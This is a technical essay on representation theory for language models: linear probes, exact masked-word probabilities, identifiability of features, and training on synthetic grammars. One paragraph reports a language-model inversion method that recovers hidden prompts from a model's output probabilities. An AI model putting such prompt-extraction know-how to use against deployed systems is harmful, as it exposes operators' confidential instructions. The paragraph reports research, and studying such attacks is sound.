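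### Would the probe succeed where theory says it must?

In Wei and colleagues' HMM proof, the gap lies outside the text that determines the label, so p* is conditioned on every word of that text.

Task A has no such position. The top symbol governs the whole sentence, so every gap removes one of the words on which the label depends. The proof does not apply to Task B either, even though half the positions of a full-length sentence lie outside the span. At those positions, p* is an average over the possible symbols for the span, just as it is an average over states in an HMM. But each symbol's word distribution now also depends on the other words outside the span, so there is no single matrix W to invert, and weights that recover the symbol in one sentence may fail in another.

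However, the lack of a position outside the span may not have caused the low scores. The probe on p* did much better on Task A, which has no such position, than on Task B, which has some. This is only weak evidence, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

Text from an HMM would provide a clearer test. Liu and colleagues generated 10 million 16-word sentences from an HMM with 100 states and 200 words, and trained recurrent networks on them. Since this HMM has twice as many words as states, the columns of W are probably independent, as the proof requires. But they report no look-up table result for this text. Their tasks were to identify the sixth and tenth hidden states, which are in the middle of the sentence, so p* at those positions again leaves out a relevant word.

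To meet its other conditions, one would add a gap before the first word and label each sentence by its most probable state at that gap. A linear rule on p* can then label every sentence correctly. If a probe trained with the settings of Liu and colleagues fell far short of 100%, it would show that those settings can make p* look worse than it is, and the result for the grammar would be in doubt. If the probe came close to 100%, poor training would be a less likely explanation for the 71.2%, although the grammar might require larger weights than the HMM. Running the same probe on the sixth and tenth states, with and without the identity of the word at that position, would show how much the missing word reduces accuracy.

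Anyone who repeats this experiment should recompute the probabilities. Liu and colleagues say they used the Viterbi algorithm for the HMM, but that algorithm finds the single most probable sequence of states. Computing p* requires a sum over all sequences, which the closely related forward algorithm provides. They may have used the name "Viterbi" loosely.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

No later paper seems to have repeated the comparison between trained features and exact probabilities. Several papers, including *The Coverage Principle* and *Nexus* (2026), cite the work of Liu and colleagues, but these citations add no evidence about the look-up table.

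In the closest later experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained masked models on text from a known grammar and probed them for quantities that the inside-outside algorithm computes, including the probability that a given stretch of words forms a unit in the tree. For two-word stretches, a linear probe's predictions on their 12-layer model had a correlation of 0.88 with the exact values. For ten-word stretches, the correlation fell to 0.51, while a small neural network used as the probe still reached 0.77. So the features contain information about long stretches that a linear probe largely misses, which may partly explain why even the best features left half of Task B unsolved. But these probes all used trained features, so the results don't show how p* would have done.

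The setting of *Transparency at the Source* would allow a more realistic replication. Its grammar has about 2.5 million rules derived from English books, and the models trained on its text have a vocabulary of nearly 24,000 words. Exact masked-word probabilities are available, as is a probe that identifies the part of speech at a position with about 90% accuracy. One could train the same probe on p* at that position, with and without the identity of the word. The main drawback is that these models are not in the saturation regime. The best masked model had a perplexity of 71.1, compared with a minimum of 63.9. Its excess loss was therefore about 0.11, some thirteen times that of the 235M transformer. If the probe on p* did better, the reason might only be that the model had not finished learning. If the probe on the features did better again, the result would no longer rest on one small random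 grammar.

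## Does it matter whether the probe reads probabilities or their logarithms?

The features may outperform p* in the grammar test partly because p* is given as probabilities rather than logarithms. A softmax layer exponentiates, so the features are linearly related to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, not to the probabilities themselves. A linear rule on logarithms can draw boundaries that no linear rule on probabilities can, and vice versa.

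### From features to log-probabilities

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(w | s) = f(s) · φ(w) − log Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum by which the layer divides. The inner products f(s) · φ(w) are the logits. Since log Z(s) is the same for every word, it disappears if one subtracts the average over the vocabulary from both sides:

log p(w | s) − (average of log p over all words) = f(s) · (φ(w) − φ̄),

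where φ̄ is the average word vector. The left side is the centred log-probability of w. As *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) notes, centring the log-probabilities gives the same vector as centring the logits.

The centred log-probabilities are therefore always a linear function of f. If the centred word vectors φ(w) − φ̄ have rank d, meaning that d of them are linearly independent, then f is also a linear function of the centred log-probabilities, because one can solve the equations for f. In the earlier toy case, the word vectors were (1, 0) for "worm", (0, 1) for "bus" and (−1, 0) for "the", and f was (2, 0). The logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, and centring them gives 2, 0 and −2. The first feature is half the difference between the centred values for "worm" and "the", which is 2. The second feature is one and a half times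 the centred value for "bus", which is 0.

The rank condition concerns the centred vectors, not the word vectors themselves. If every word vector had a 1 as its last entry, the last feature would add the same amount to every logit, and normalisation would cancel it. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows in general that a model's predictions depend on f only through its inner products with differences between word vectors, so any part of f at right angles to all those differences has no effect.

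In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent result using log-ratios, such as log p("worm") − log p("the"), instead of centred logarithms. To recover hidden prompts from a model's outputs, they compressed the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary into a vector about as long as f, with no noticeable loss. From a single prediction by Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 24.3% of prompts exactly, while an earlier method that used the full set of log-probabilities recovered 17.0%. For the base model, Llama 2, the figures were 27.0% and 26.6%.

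### What follows for probes

The consequences for probes take only a few more steps. The deductions and examples here are elementary and do not come from the literature.

Suppose that a model predicts exactly, so that p equals p*, and that its centred word vectors have rank d. Its features at a gap are then a linear function of log p*, and every linear probe on them is also a linear probe on log p*, with different weights. Therefore

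L(log p*) ≤ L(f).

Under these conditions the features can still beat p*, but they cannot beat its logarithm.

Probes on the features may do worse than probes on log p*, because centring the log-probabilities discards one number, log Z. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) proves that the log-probabilities of a model with d features can span d + 1 dimensions. The extra dimension can matter when a probe has to tell "certain" from "uncertain" in the language of "worm" and "bus". A case is uncertain if q(1 − q) ≥ 0.24, where q is the probability of "worm". No linear rule on p* can separate the uncertain cases, because they lie in the middle of the range of q. Taking logarithms turns the cut-off into log q + log(1 − q) ≥ log 0.24, which is a linear rule on log p*. A model with one feature and word vectors of 1 and −1 has f = ½ log(q/(1 − q)). The uncertain cases are also in the middle of the range of f, so a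 linear probe on f fails too.

The inequality does not settle the grammar test because two of its premises may not hold there. It assumes that f and log p* are computed from the same masked text, but the transformer that Liu and colleagues probed apparently received complete sentences. Features that reflect the visible word can outperform both p* and log p*. The inequality also assumes that the probe reads the vectors that enter the softmax layer directly. BERT has a small non-linear layer just before the softmax layer, and Liu and colleagues built on a BERT implementation. If their probe read the vectors below that non-linear layer, the features need not be linear in the log-probabilities.

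### Two tasks with opposite winners

A linear probe's score at the midpoint of two inputs is the average of their scores, so a probe that labels both inputs negative must also label the midpoint negative. But the midpoint of two distributions depends on whether one averages their probabilities or the logarithms of those probabilities.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares two such midpoints. One is the average of two contexts' features, and the other is the average of their mean word vectors, which Saunshi and colleagues call conditional mean features. Averaging the features favours outputs that are likely in both contexts, like a logical AND. Averaging the mean word vectors corresponds to mixing the two distributions, so outputs that are likely in either context keep some of their probability, like a logical OR. In a test with MetaCLIP-2, a model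 that matches captions to images, a picture of a black-and-white dog was substantially more probable midway between the features for "a black dog" and "a white dog" than it was for either caption.

A task that requires two words to be likely together favours logarithms. Let three words have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and let the label be positive if p₁p₂ > p₃². The distribution (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) is positive, because 0.168 exceeds 0.032. The distributions (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) and (0.02, 0.80, 0.18) are negative, because their product is only 0.016. The positive distribution lies exactly midway between the negative ones, so no linear rule on the probabilities can label all three correctly. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

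log p₁ + log p₂ − 2 log p₃ > 0,

which is a linear rule. It gives the positive distribution a score of 1.65 and the negative ones −0.71. The weights 1, 1 and −2 add up to zero, so log Z cancels, and a linear probe on the features of an exact model can apply the same rule.

A task in which either of two words will do can favour probabilities. With three words, the condition p₁ + p₂ > p₃ just means that p₃ is below a half, which a cut-off on log p₃ can also detect. With a fourth word, logarithms can fail. Consider a language of two-word sentences in which the second word determines the probabilities of the first, given here in parts out of 130:

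| Second word | First word "hen" | "duck" | "boat" | "net" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hen | 49 | 1 | 40 | 40 | positive |
| duck | 1 | 49 | 40 | 40 | positive |
| boat | 7 | 7 | 16 | 100 | negative |
| net | 7 | 7 | 100 | 16 | negative |

The first word is missing, and the label is positive if "hen" and "duck" together are more likely than "boat". Adding the probabilities of "hen" and "duck" and subtracting that of "boat" gives the right sign in every row.

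No linear rule on the logarithms can classify all four rows correctly. In each column, the two positive entries have the same product as the two negative ones: 49 × 1 = 7 × 7 and 40 × 40 = 16 × 100. Their logarithms therefore have the same sum, so whatever the weights and constant, the scores of the two positive rows have the same total as the scores of the two negative rows. A correct rule would make the first total positive and the second negative. A model with three features can predict this language exactly, and if its centred word vectors have rank 3, every linear probe on its features gets at least one of the four cases wrong.

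This language also meets the independence condition of Wei and colleagues, since each word can serve as its own hidden state. By their theorem, a linear rule on p* is always right here. The example shows that a linear probe on features can do strictly worse than one on p*, even when the model predicts perfectly.

### Which form suits real tasks?

Probabilities suit labels for which several words are interchangeable. If "brilliant" and "superb" both indicate a favourable review, the useful quantity is the sum of their probabilities. Logarithms suit labels that depend on several independent clues. If each of two such clues multiplies the odds of a label by four, then by Bayes' rule the two together multiply the odds by sixteen. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which a linear probe can do. This may matter when a probe combines evidence from all the positions of a sentence,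 as in the grammar test.

The GPT-2 results of Saunshi and colleagues allow a partial comparison. The features f are linear in the model's log-probabilities, up to log Z, while the conditional mean features Φp are linear in its probabilities. Both vectors have 768 entries. According to Park and colleagues, each vector determines the other if log Z is strictly convex in f, which is true when the rank condition holds. The vectors then carry the same information, so f's better performance must come from its form or from how the probes were fitted.

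f led on every task in the main comparison, including the grading of film-review sentences on a five-point scale, where it scored 49.2% and Φp 43.5%. With a prompt, the scores were 49.4% and 48.6%. The comparison is still tilted towards logarithms, because every linear rule on the centred log-probabilities is available to a probe on f, while a probe on Φp can use only some of the linear rules on the probabilities.

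Probes on f may also do better because logarithms spread out differences that probabilities compress, so f's lead doesn't show that these tasks require words to be likely together. If the probability of a word rises from 99% to 99.9%, the logarithm of its odds rises by 2.3, but the probability rises by only 0.009. Park and colleagues found that predictions are often so concentrated on a few words that moving f in some directions hardly changes Φp. A probe on Φp then needs very large weights to detect those changes, and ordinary training may not reach them.

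In the grammar test, a linear probe on log p* would directly measure the effect of taking logarithms. Liu and colleagues report no such probe, although it would need only the probabilities they had already computed. If it scored well above the 71.2% that p* reached on Task A, logarithms would explain that part of the features' lead. However, a random grammar may make some words impossible in some gaps, and zero has no logarithm. The experimenter would have to replace zeros with a small positive number and check that the choice of number did not affect the result.

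### Feature directions that the predictions do not reveal

The centred word vectors add up to zero, so for a vocabulary of V words, at most V − 1 of them are linearly independent. The rank condition therefore fails whenever a model has V or more features.

This is the case for most of the transformers in the grammar test. The language has 200 words, and the nine model shapes that Liu and colleagues list have between 64 and 1,536 features per position. Six of them have 256 or more. In the 235M model, which has 1,024, at most 199 directions can affect the relative probabilities of the 200 words, and at least 825 cannot. (The output layer also has vectors for thousands of BERT tokens that never occur in the language. The remaining directions can change how the model divides a negligible probability among those tokens, which hardly affects the loss.)

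A linear probe can use all 1,024 feature directions. In the language of "worm" and "bus", suppose the word vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second feature has no effect on the predictions, so the network could store anything there. If it stored q(1 − q), a linear probe on f would separate "certain" from "uncertain" perfectly. In general, a probe on a wide model with exact predictions could beat even a probe on log p* if training happened to put useful information in directions that don't affect the predictions, though the algebra gives no reason to expect this.

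Such directions cannot fully explain the grammar result. The models with 64, 128 and 192 features are narrow enough to meet the rank condition, yet their features also beat p* on Task B.

Narrow models, however, may be unable to match p* exactly. According to *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), this happens when the true log-probabilities vary across contexts in more independent ways than the model has features. A 64-feature model of the 200-word language can be exact only if the centred values of log p* span at most 64 dimensions. The two premises of the inequality therefore require enough features for the model to predict exactly, but few enough for its predictions to determine all of them.

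Large language models usually have far more tokens than features. GPT-3.5 Turbo has 100,277 tokens and, by an outside estimate, about 4,600 features. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) notes that a model's outputs lie in a space of at most d dimensions, and exactly d only if the matrices have full rank. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is large enough to meet this condition, but the word vectors may still come close to violating it. Nazir and colleagues got better results with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first d, probably because some of the first d had nearly dependent vectors. Wu and colleagues found that the word vectors of several GPT-2 and OPT models are close to low-rank. In that case, some feature directions barely affect the predictions, and a probe on the log-probabilities needs large weights to recover them.

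### Tasks defined on logits

Wu and colleagues define tasks through the logits of a few relevant words. They assume that the true distribution itself has softmax form, with its own features and word vectors. A trained model has different logits but a small excess loss. They ask when a rule on the true logits has a counterpart that works on the trained model's logits, and identify two obstacles.

One obstacle is that logits are sensitive to rare words, which Theorem 1 quantifies. If a word has a true probability p₋ ≤ 1/2, a model can lower its logit by s while adding at most 2sp₋ to the KL divergence. For a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000, lowering the logit by 10 adds at most 0.002, a quarter of the 235M transformer's excess loss of 0.008. Yet the same change shifts a rule's score by 10 if the rule gives this word's logit a weight of 1. A model can therefore be very close to the minimum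 loss while its features are far from any linear function of log p*.

With the thresholds that Wu and colleagues add to remove this sensitivity, the rule has the form

score = Σ aⱼ max(zⱼ − bⱼ, 0), summed over the relevant words,

where zⱼ is the logit of word j, bⱼ its threshold and aⱼ its weight. This makes the rule a small neural network instead of a linear probe. In effect, it treats rare words much as a rule on probabilities would, while keeping the logarithmic scale for likely ones.

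The thresholds make the other obstacle, shift invariance, more serious. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Theorem 2 uses this to construct logits that give perfect predictions but are useless for the task. Subtracting a large enough number puts every logit below its threshold, so the score is zero for every text. The shift would not affect a linear rule without thresholds whose weights add up to zero. Centring the logits would remove the shift but bring back the first obstacle, because the average over the vocabulary includes all the rare words.

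### The anchor vector

Wu and colleagues instead measure each logit against the bulk, a large set of words that have nothing to do with the task. Let Z_bulk be the part of Z that comes from those words. The anchor-vector hypothesis is that some fixed vector v₀ satisfies

f(s) · v₀ ≈ log Z_bulk(s)

for every text. Subtracting v₀ from a word's vector then gives

f(s) · (φ(w) − v₀) ≈ log(p(w | s) / p(bulk | s)),

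the logarithm of the word's probability relative to that of the bulk. The shift cancels, and the individual rare words matter little, because Z_bulk adds up exponentials and likely words dominate the sum.

For a fixed set of bulk words, the gradient of log Z_bulk with respect to f is the average of those words' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the hypothesis holds and log Z_bulk is linear in f, this average is the same in every context, even though the likely words change from text to text.

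Wu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on seven models, using about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. At each position they removed the most probable words, treated the rest as the bulk, and fitted v₀ by least squares. The table gives the mean squared error. log Z_bulk was typically around 10, with a standard deviation of similar size.

| Model | No words removed | Top 100 removed | Top 10,000 removed |
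|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 625.8 | 665.2 | 727.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.765 | 0.301 | 0.240 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.730 | 0.074 | 0.0022 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.772 | 0.065 | 0.0019 |
| OPT-125M | 0.669 | 0.044 | 0.0006 |
| OPT-350M | 2.245 | 0.759 | 0.428 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.523 | 0.040 | 0.0006 |

The fit is very good for four of the models and weaker for GPT-2 Medium and OPT-350M. It fails completely for the smallest GPT-2, where a typical error is about 25. Saunshi and colleagues ran their probes on this version of GPT-2, so the anchor vector cannot explain why its features did so well. Wu and colleagues do not know why the vector exists in the other models. They rule out one simple explanation, that the word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, because this would make Z nearly constant, and Z varies greatly from text to text in the models they examined.

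### What the anchor vector guarantees

If an anchor vector exists, Theorem 3 bounds the share of texts that the rule misclassifies when one applies it to the trained model's logits:

error rate ≤ 288ε / (μ p_b² Γ²).

Here ε is the excess pre-training loss. The coverage μ plays the same role as γ in the bound of Saunshi and colleagues, and p_b is the bulk's smallest total probability in any context. The margin Γ is the smallest distance of any text's true score from zero, divided by the number of relevant words and by the largest weight.

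In the proof, a text gets the wrong label only if the trained model's logits differ from the true ones by at least the margin. The anchor vector rules out shifts in the logits that leave the probabilities unchanged, so this difference must change either the probability of the bulk or the probabilities of the relevant words. By Pinsker's inequality, each misclassified text then adds at least a fixed amount to the KL divergence, so a model with a small average divergence can misclassify only a few texts.

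The error bound is proportional to the excess loss ε, so reducing ε tenfold makes the bound ten times smaller. The added term in the bound of Saunshi and colleagues is proportional to the square root of ε. But the constants in the error bound are large. With μ = 0.1, p_b = 0.5 and Γ = 1, an excess loss of 0.00001 gives an error rate of at most 11.5%. For an excess loss of 0.008, like that of the 235M transformer, the bound is 102% even with perfect coverage and a margin of 3, so it guarantees nothing.

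The theorem also requires Γ to be more than eight times the largest error of the anchor approximation on any text. The experiments measured the average squared error, which is a weaker test. For GPT-2 XL with the top 100 words removed, the typical error is about 0.25, so Γ would have to exceed 2 even if no text had a larger error. Removing the top 10,000 words reduces the typical error to 0.04, but the remaining words then have very little total probability, and p_b is squared in the bound. Wu and colleagues did not test the theorem on a downstream task, so they do not show how accurate a rule on anchored logits would be in practice or whether it would outperform a linear probe on f.

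## Can models with the same predictions have different features?

Theory and experiment seem to disagree on whether models with the same predictions can have different features. If two softmax models make identical predictions, a linear map usually turns one model's features into the other's, so linear probes should do equally well on both. Yet Liu and colleagues found models with almost the same pre-training loss whose probes differ in accuracy by several points. This matters for explaining why probes do better on the features than on p*. If predictions determine the features up to a linear map, the advantage follows from p* and the form of the output layer. Otherwise, part of it depends on how the network was built and trained.

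### Why identical predictions should mean equivalent features

Take two models with d features each. One has features f and word vectors φ, the other has f′ and φ′, and both give every word the same probability in every context. They then also agree on the ratio of any two words' probabilities. The normalising sum cancels in that ratio, so taking logarithms gives

f(s) · (φ(a) − φ(b)) = f′(s) · (φ′(a) − φ′(b))

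for any words a and b. Now choose d pairs of words whose differences are linearly independent in both models, and make these differences the columns of two square matrices, D and D′. The d equations together are Dᵀf(s) = D′ᵀf′(s), and therefore

f(s) = A f′(s), where A = (Dᵀ)⁻¹D′ᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) give this proof in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* and call the property linear identifiability. A probe with weights v on f produces the same scores as a probe with weights Aᵀv on f′. Since A is invertible, every probe on f′ also has a matching probe on f, so L(f) = L(f′).

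The proof needs d independent differences between word vectors, and hence at least d + 1 words. Marconato and colleagues' version of the requirement, called the diversity condition, is that the features of all possible texts span all d dimensions and that the differences between word vectors do too. If both models have d features, only one of them needs to meet the condition. The part about word vectors is the rank condition that makes f a linear function of the centred log-probabilities.

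Marconato and colleagues also prove a weaker result that doesn't require the diversity condition or equal numbers of features. They split each model's feature vector into a part that affects the predictions and a remainder that does not. If two models make the same predictions, the parts that affect predictions have the same number of dimensions, and an invertible linear map connects them. The remainders can differ in any way, including non-linearly. A linear property that depends only on the parts that affect predictions therefore holds in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, this applies to whether a linear probe on a text's features can reproduce the answer the model would give if a question such as "Is the text written in English?" followed the text.

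If a narrow model meets the rank condition and a wide model makes exactly the same predictions, the best linear probe on the wide model has a loss no higher than the best one on the narrow model. This is because the narrow model's features are a linear function of the centred log-probabilities, which are in turn a linear function of the wide model's features. Any linear probe on the narrow model can therefore be reproduced on the wide one. The wide model's best loss can be lower if its features contain useful information in directions that do not affect its predictions.

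Roeder and colleagues looked for the linear relation in four sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and measured canonical correlation, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of features that correlate most strongly. An average of 1 means that a linear map connects the two sets. The features just before the output layer were much more alike across the four sizes than the vectors in three earlier layers, which is consistent with the theorem. But the four models do not make identical predictions, and the average correlation can be high even when the features differ in the one direction that a particular task needs.

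### Text from a hidden Markov model and from OPT

Liu and colleagues looked for differences between models on their grammar text and on two other kinds of generated text. One kind comes from the HMM with 100 states and 200 words. They chose its probabilities at random but in blocks, so the states fall into groups and a sentence never leaves the group it starts in. The models are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, with 4 to 135 million parameters. Even the smallest comes close to the lowest possible loss on this text, 3.758. The two tasks are to name the sixth hidden state and to name the tenth, and each has 100,000 labelled sentences.

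The other text is closer to English. Liu and colleagues sampled 200 million sentences of up to 24 tokens from the 125M-parameter version of OPT, allowing only its 2,000 most frequent tokens. OPT predicts the next token, so the probability of a complete sentence is the product of its next-token probabilities. These sentence probabilities determine p* for a gap, as they do for the grammar. The lowest possible loss is 1.865.

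The tasks for the OPT text are two standard English benchmarks, QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a given question) and SST-2 (classifying sentiment into two classes). The benchmark sentences were written by people rather than sampled from OPT, so two models can make nearly the same predictions on typical OPT text and still make different predictions on these sentences. The comparisons for the grammar and the HMM avoid this problem because their training text and task text come from the same source.

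### Gains at nearly equal loss

Beyond a certain size, larger models barely reduced the pre-training loss, but linear probes on their features kept improving. The table gives the gains that Liu and colleagues report from using larger models with the same pre-training loss.

| Training text | Task | Lowest possible loss | Gain in probe accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Task B | 3.196 | 6.9 |
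| HMM | Tenth hidden state | 3.758 | 4.5 |
| OPT | QNLI | 1.865 | 2.0 |

In another series of grammar models, accuracy on Task B rose from 40.4% with 9 million parameters to 50.5% with 950 million. Models in this range had losses between 3.204 and 3.208. Training cannot reduce the loss below 3.196, so the reducible loss ranged from 0.008 to 0.012. It was 50% larger for the worst predictor than for the best, although their total losses differed by only about 0.1%.

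Longer training had a similar effect, which neither architecture nor size can explain because both stay the same during training. A 41M transformer kept improving on Task C after its loss had levelled off. With plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy rose after convergence by 1.6 points on Task C for a 235M transformer and 4.0 points on the tenth hidden state for a 67M LSTM. Liu and colleagues also plotted the KL divergence from p*, which leaves out the entropy and so makes small changes easier to see, and found that it too flattened, though above zero.

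Two checks used real text. A 25M transformer trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, continued to improve on SST-2 late in training. Liu and colleagues also trained a 330M transformer on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, with and without dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both versions reached a loss of 1.85. After fine-tuning, the version trained with dropout and weight decay scored 84.4% on QNLI and 90.8% on SST-2, and the version trained without them scored 83.0% and 89.5%. These checks make it less likely that the effect occurs only in artificial languages. But fine-tuning changes the features, and we cannot tell how much these models still had to learn because nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text.

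### A model trained to do badly

The adversarially trained transformer is a more direct test. Liu and colleagues set out to produce a network that predicts words well but has poor features for the task. At each step they drew two separate sets of labelled examples from the task's training data. They fitted a linear classifier to the features of the first set, using a formula that gives the best weights at once, and measured its loss on the second. They then adjusted the network to minimise

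pre-training loss − λ × (the classifier's loss on the second set),

where λ sets the strength of the sabotage. The minus sign rewards the network for features on which a freshly fitted classifier fails on new examples.

The resulting 235M model had a pre-training loss of 3.206, compared with 3.204 for the normally trained model. Linear probes on its features scored 83.1% on Task A, compared with 89.9% for the normal model. The scores were 42.3% compared with 49.2% on Task B, and 50.2% compared with 55.7% on Task C. These gaps of 5.5 to 6.9 points are several times the variation between repeated fits of the probe, which was at most 1.5 points.

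The two networks have the same architecture and size, so a transformer can predict almost as well as a normal one and still have clearly worse features. This does not show that ordinary training would produce such a network, because the sabotage used the task's labels, which are not available in pre-training. The sabotaged features also still beat the look-up table, by 11.9 points on Task A and 2.6 on Task B, so most of whatever gives trained features their lead over p* remained on Task A, but much less remained on Task B.

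### How nearly equal loss leaves room for different features

The theorem requires identical predictions, but these models' predictions are only close to p*. By Pinsker's inequality, excess losses of 0.008 and 0.010 allow the normal and adversarial models to distribute up to 13% of the probability differently in an average context.

Much smaller differences between models' predictions can affect a probe's accuracy. Suppose a rare word has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in half of all contexts and 1 in a million in the other half, and nothing else in the predictions changes. The probe's task is to tell which half a context belongs to. In an exact softmax model, the rare word's logit, relative to any other word's, differs by 4.6 between the halves, so a linear probe on the features can classify every context correctly. Another model might give the word its average probability in every context.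 Its excess loss would be about 0.00003, roughly 1/250 of the 235M transformer's, but its features need not distinguish the halves at all.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two softmax models can be arbitrarily close to zero, but still above it, while their features are far from being a linear map of each other. In their construction, all word vectors have the same length, and each text's features point most nearly towards the vector of one word, which is therefore the most probable. The second model rearranges the word vectors and moves each text's features along with the vector of its most probable word. Both models then have the same most probable word for every text, but different words come second and third. As the word vectors grow longer, the most probable word's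 probability approaches 1, and the disagreement about the other words adds less and less to the KL divergence.

In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length of the word vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between their features stayed at about 0.001, as low as it would be for unrelated vectors.

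This construction relies on predictions that are almost certain. The grammar text is far less predictable, so the theorem does not establish how large the effect could be there. But if many words are very unlikely in a given gap, two models can assign them different log-probabilities while their predictions stay nearly the same, as in the rare-word example. Features that no linear map connects may also work equally well for a particular task, so the theorem allows probe accuracies to differ but does not imply that they will.

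Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two features on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Two runs of the same network reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the features of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships, and in the other between those of automobiles and horses. The average canonical correlation between the two runs' features was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models' predictions was about 1.1, so their predictions differed substantially too. Equal losses guarantee similar predictions only when both losses are close to the minimum, which is why Liu and colleagues needed text with a known minimum loss.

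A stricter measure of closeness does constrain the features. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much the difference between two models' log-probabilities varies across texts and across words. Unlike the KL divergence, it weights rare words as heavily as common ones. If this distance is at most ε and the models have d features, the dissimilarity of their features is at most 2dε, where 0 is a perfect match. With 1,024 features, ε would have to be below 0.0005 for the bound to exclude anything. The theorem also requires a somewhat stronger form of the diversity condition.

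Most of the models don't meet that condition, because they have more features than the grammar and the HMM have words. The normal and the adversarial transformer could therefore make exactly the same predictions and still differ in directions that a probe can read but that don't affect the output. The OPT text has a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens and the widest transformer has 1,536 features, so the condition can hold there. The gain from size was smallest on that text, which fits this explanation, but the task there, QNLI, is also very different, and probes on it scored less than 60% where guessing gives about 50%.

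The probes also seem to have been run on complete sentences, whereas the theorem covers the vector a model uses to predict a hidden word. Two models that make the same predictions for every hidden word may still represent visible words differently.

Finally, measured probe accuracy can differ between two models even when L(f) is the same. If a useful feature is a thousand times smaller in one model than in the other, and the matching entry of its word vectors is a thousand times larger, the two models make the same predictions and have the same best probe loss. But a probe on the smaller feature needs a much larger weight, which ordinary training may not reach.

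None of the experiments meets the theorem's conditions, so they do not contradict it. They still give reason not to judge a model's features by pre-training loss alone. A developer who compared only the losses of the normal and the adversarial transformer would have no reason to prefer either.

### Large models seem to follow their loss

Studies of large language models often reach the opposite conclusion. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained next-word models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text, and tested them throughout training on 12 tasks, including general-knowledge questions, reading comprehension and school mathematics. On each task, all three sizes fell on the same curve of score against pre-training loss. The rank correlation between loss and score, which would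 be −1 if a lower loss always went with a higher score, was −0.996 on the factual questions of TriviaQA. The weakest correlation was −0.804, on MMLU's exam questions, where models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and different amounts of training text, largely followed the same curves.

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) introduced a related method, which predicts a model's loss on one kind of text from its loss on another. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, applied it to more than 6,000 checkpoints of models with different designs. They found that

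test loss ≈ K × (training loss − E)^κ + E′,

where E and E′ are the lowest losses reachable on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pre-training text shifted this curve substantially. Changing the model's size or the optimiser's settings had little or no effect, and even replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, which works on quite different principles, made only a slight difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models trained on the same data to similar losses will perform very similarly on downstream tests.

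Du and colleagues respond that Liu and colleagues' theory applies only in the saturation regime, and that large language models are far from it. They also point out that Liu and colleagues studied fine-tuning, while they themselves study prompting. The first point is fair, although the real-text checks suggest that the effect doesn't vanish outside that regime. The second is more important than it may seem, and it also applies to linear probes.

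A prompted model answers with its own output probabilities. Mayilvahanan and colleagues likewise measure test loss from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Two models with identical predictions therefore get identical scores in both studies, however much their features differ, so neither study could have distinguished the normal transformer from the adversarial one if their predictions had matched exactly. The two studies do show that models with the same average loss on the same data also tend to agree in their predictions on the particular texts in these tests.

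The studies would also miss small effects. A correlation computed over a whole training run mostly reflects the large improvements in both loss and score. If models of one size consistently scored a point or two higher at equal loss, the correlation could still be close to −1. Du and colleagues did not vary the training algorithm, and they varied the architecture only in a check on published models. They cite earlier work in which architecture changed fine-tuned performance at equal loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied both the algorithm and the architecture, but they did not train any network to have bad features.

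Loss does not always determine scores, even for output probabilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over some or all of the range. The results also depended on which text they used to measure the loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, one pre-training corpus looked better than another when they used web text, and worse when they used computer code.

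Models with the same average loss can make different predictions on a task's texts, so these exceptions do not show that models with the same predictions have different features. To test that, one would have to probe the features of models whose predictions match on those texts. Liu and colleagues came closest with the grammar and the HMM, where the task's texts come from the same source as the training text and the remaining error is small and known.

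## Does the training algorithm's preference for flat solutions explain the advantage?

A large network can reach the same minimal pre-training loss with many settings of its parameters. Liu and colleagues propose that ordinary training drifts among these settings towards flatter ones, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and that flatter networks have more useful features. They prove that training drifts this way only under restrictive assumptions. Their evidence that flatness improves features is mostly correlational, though they also prove it for one very simple language.

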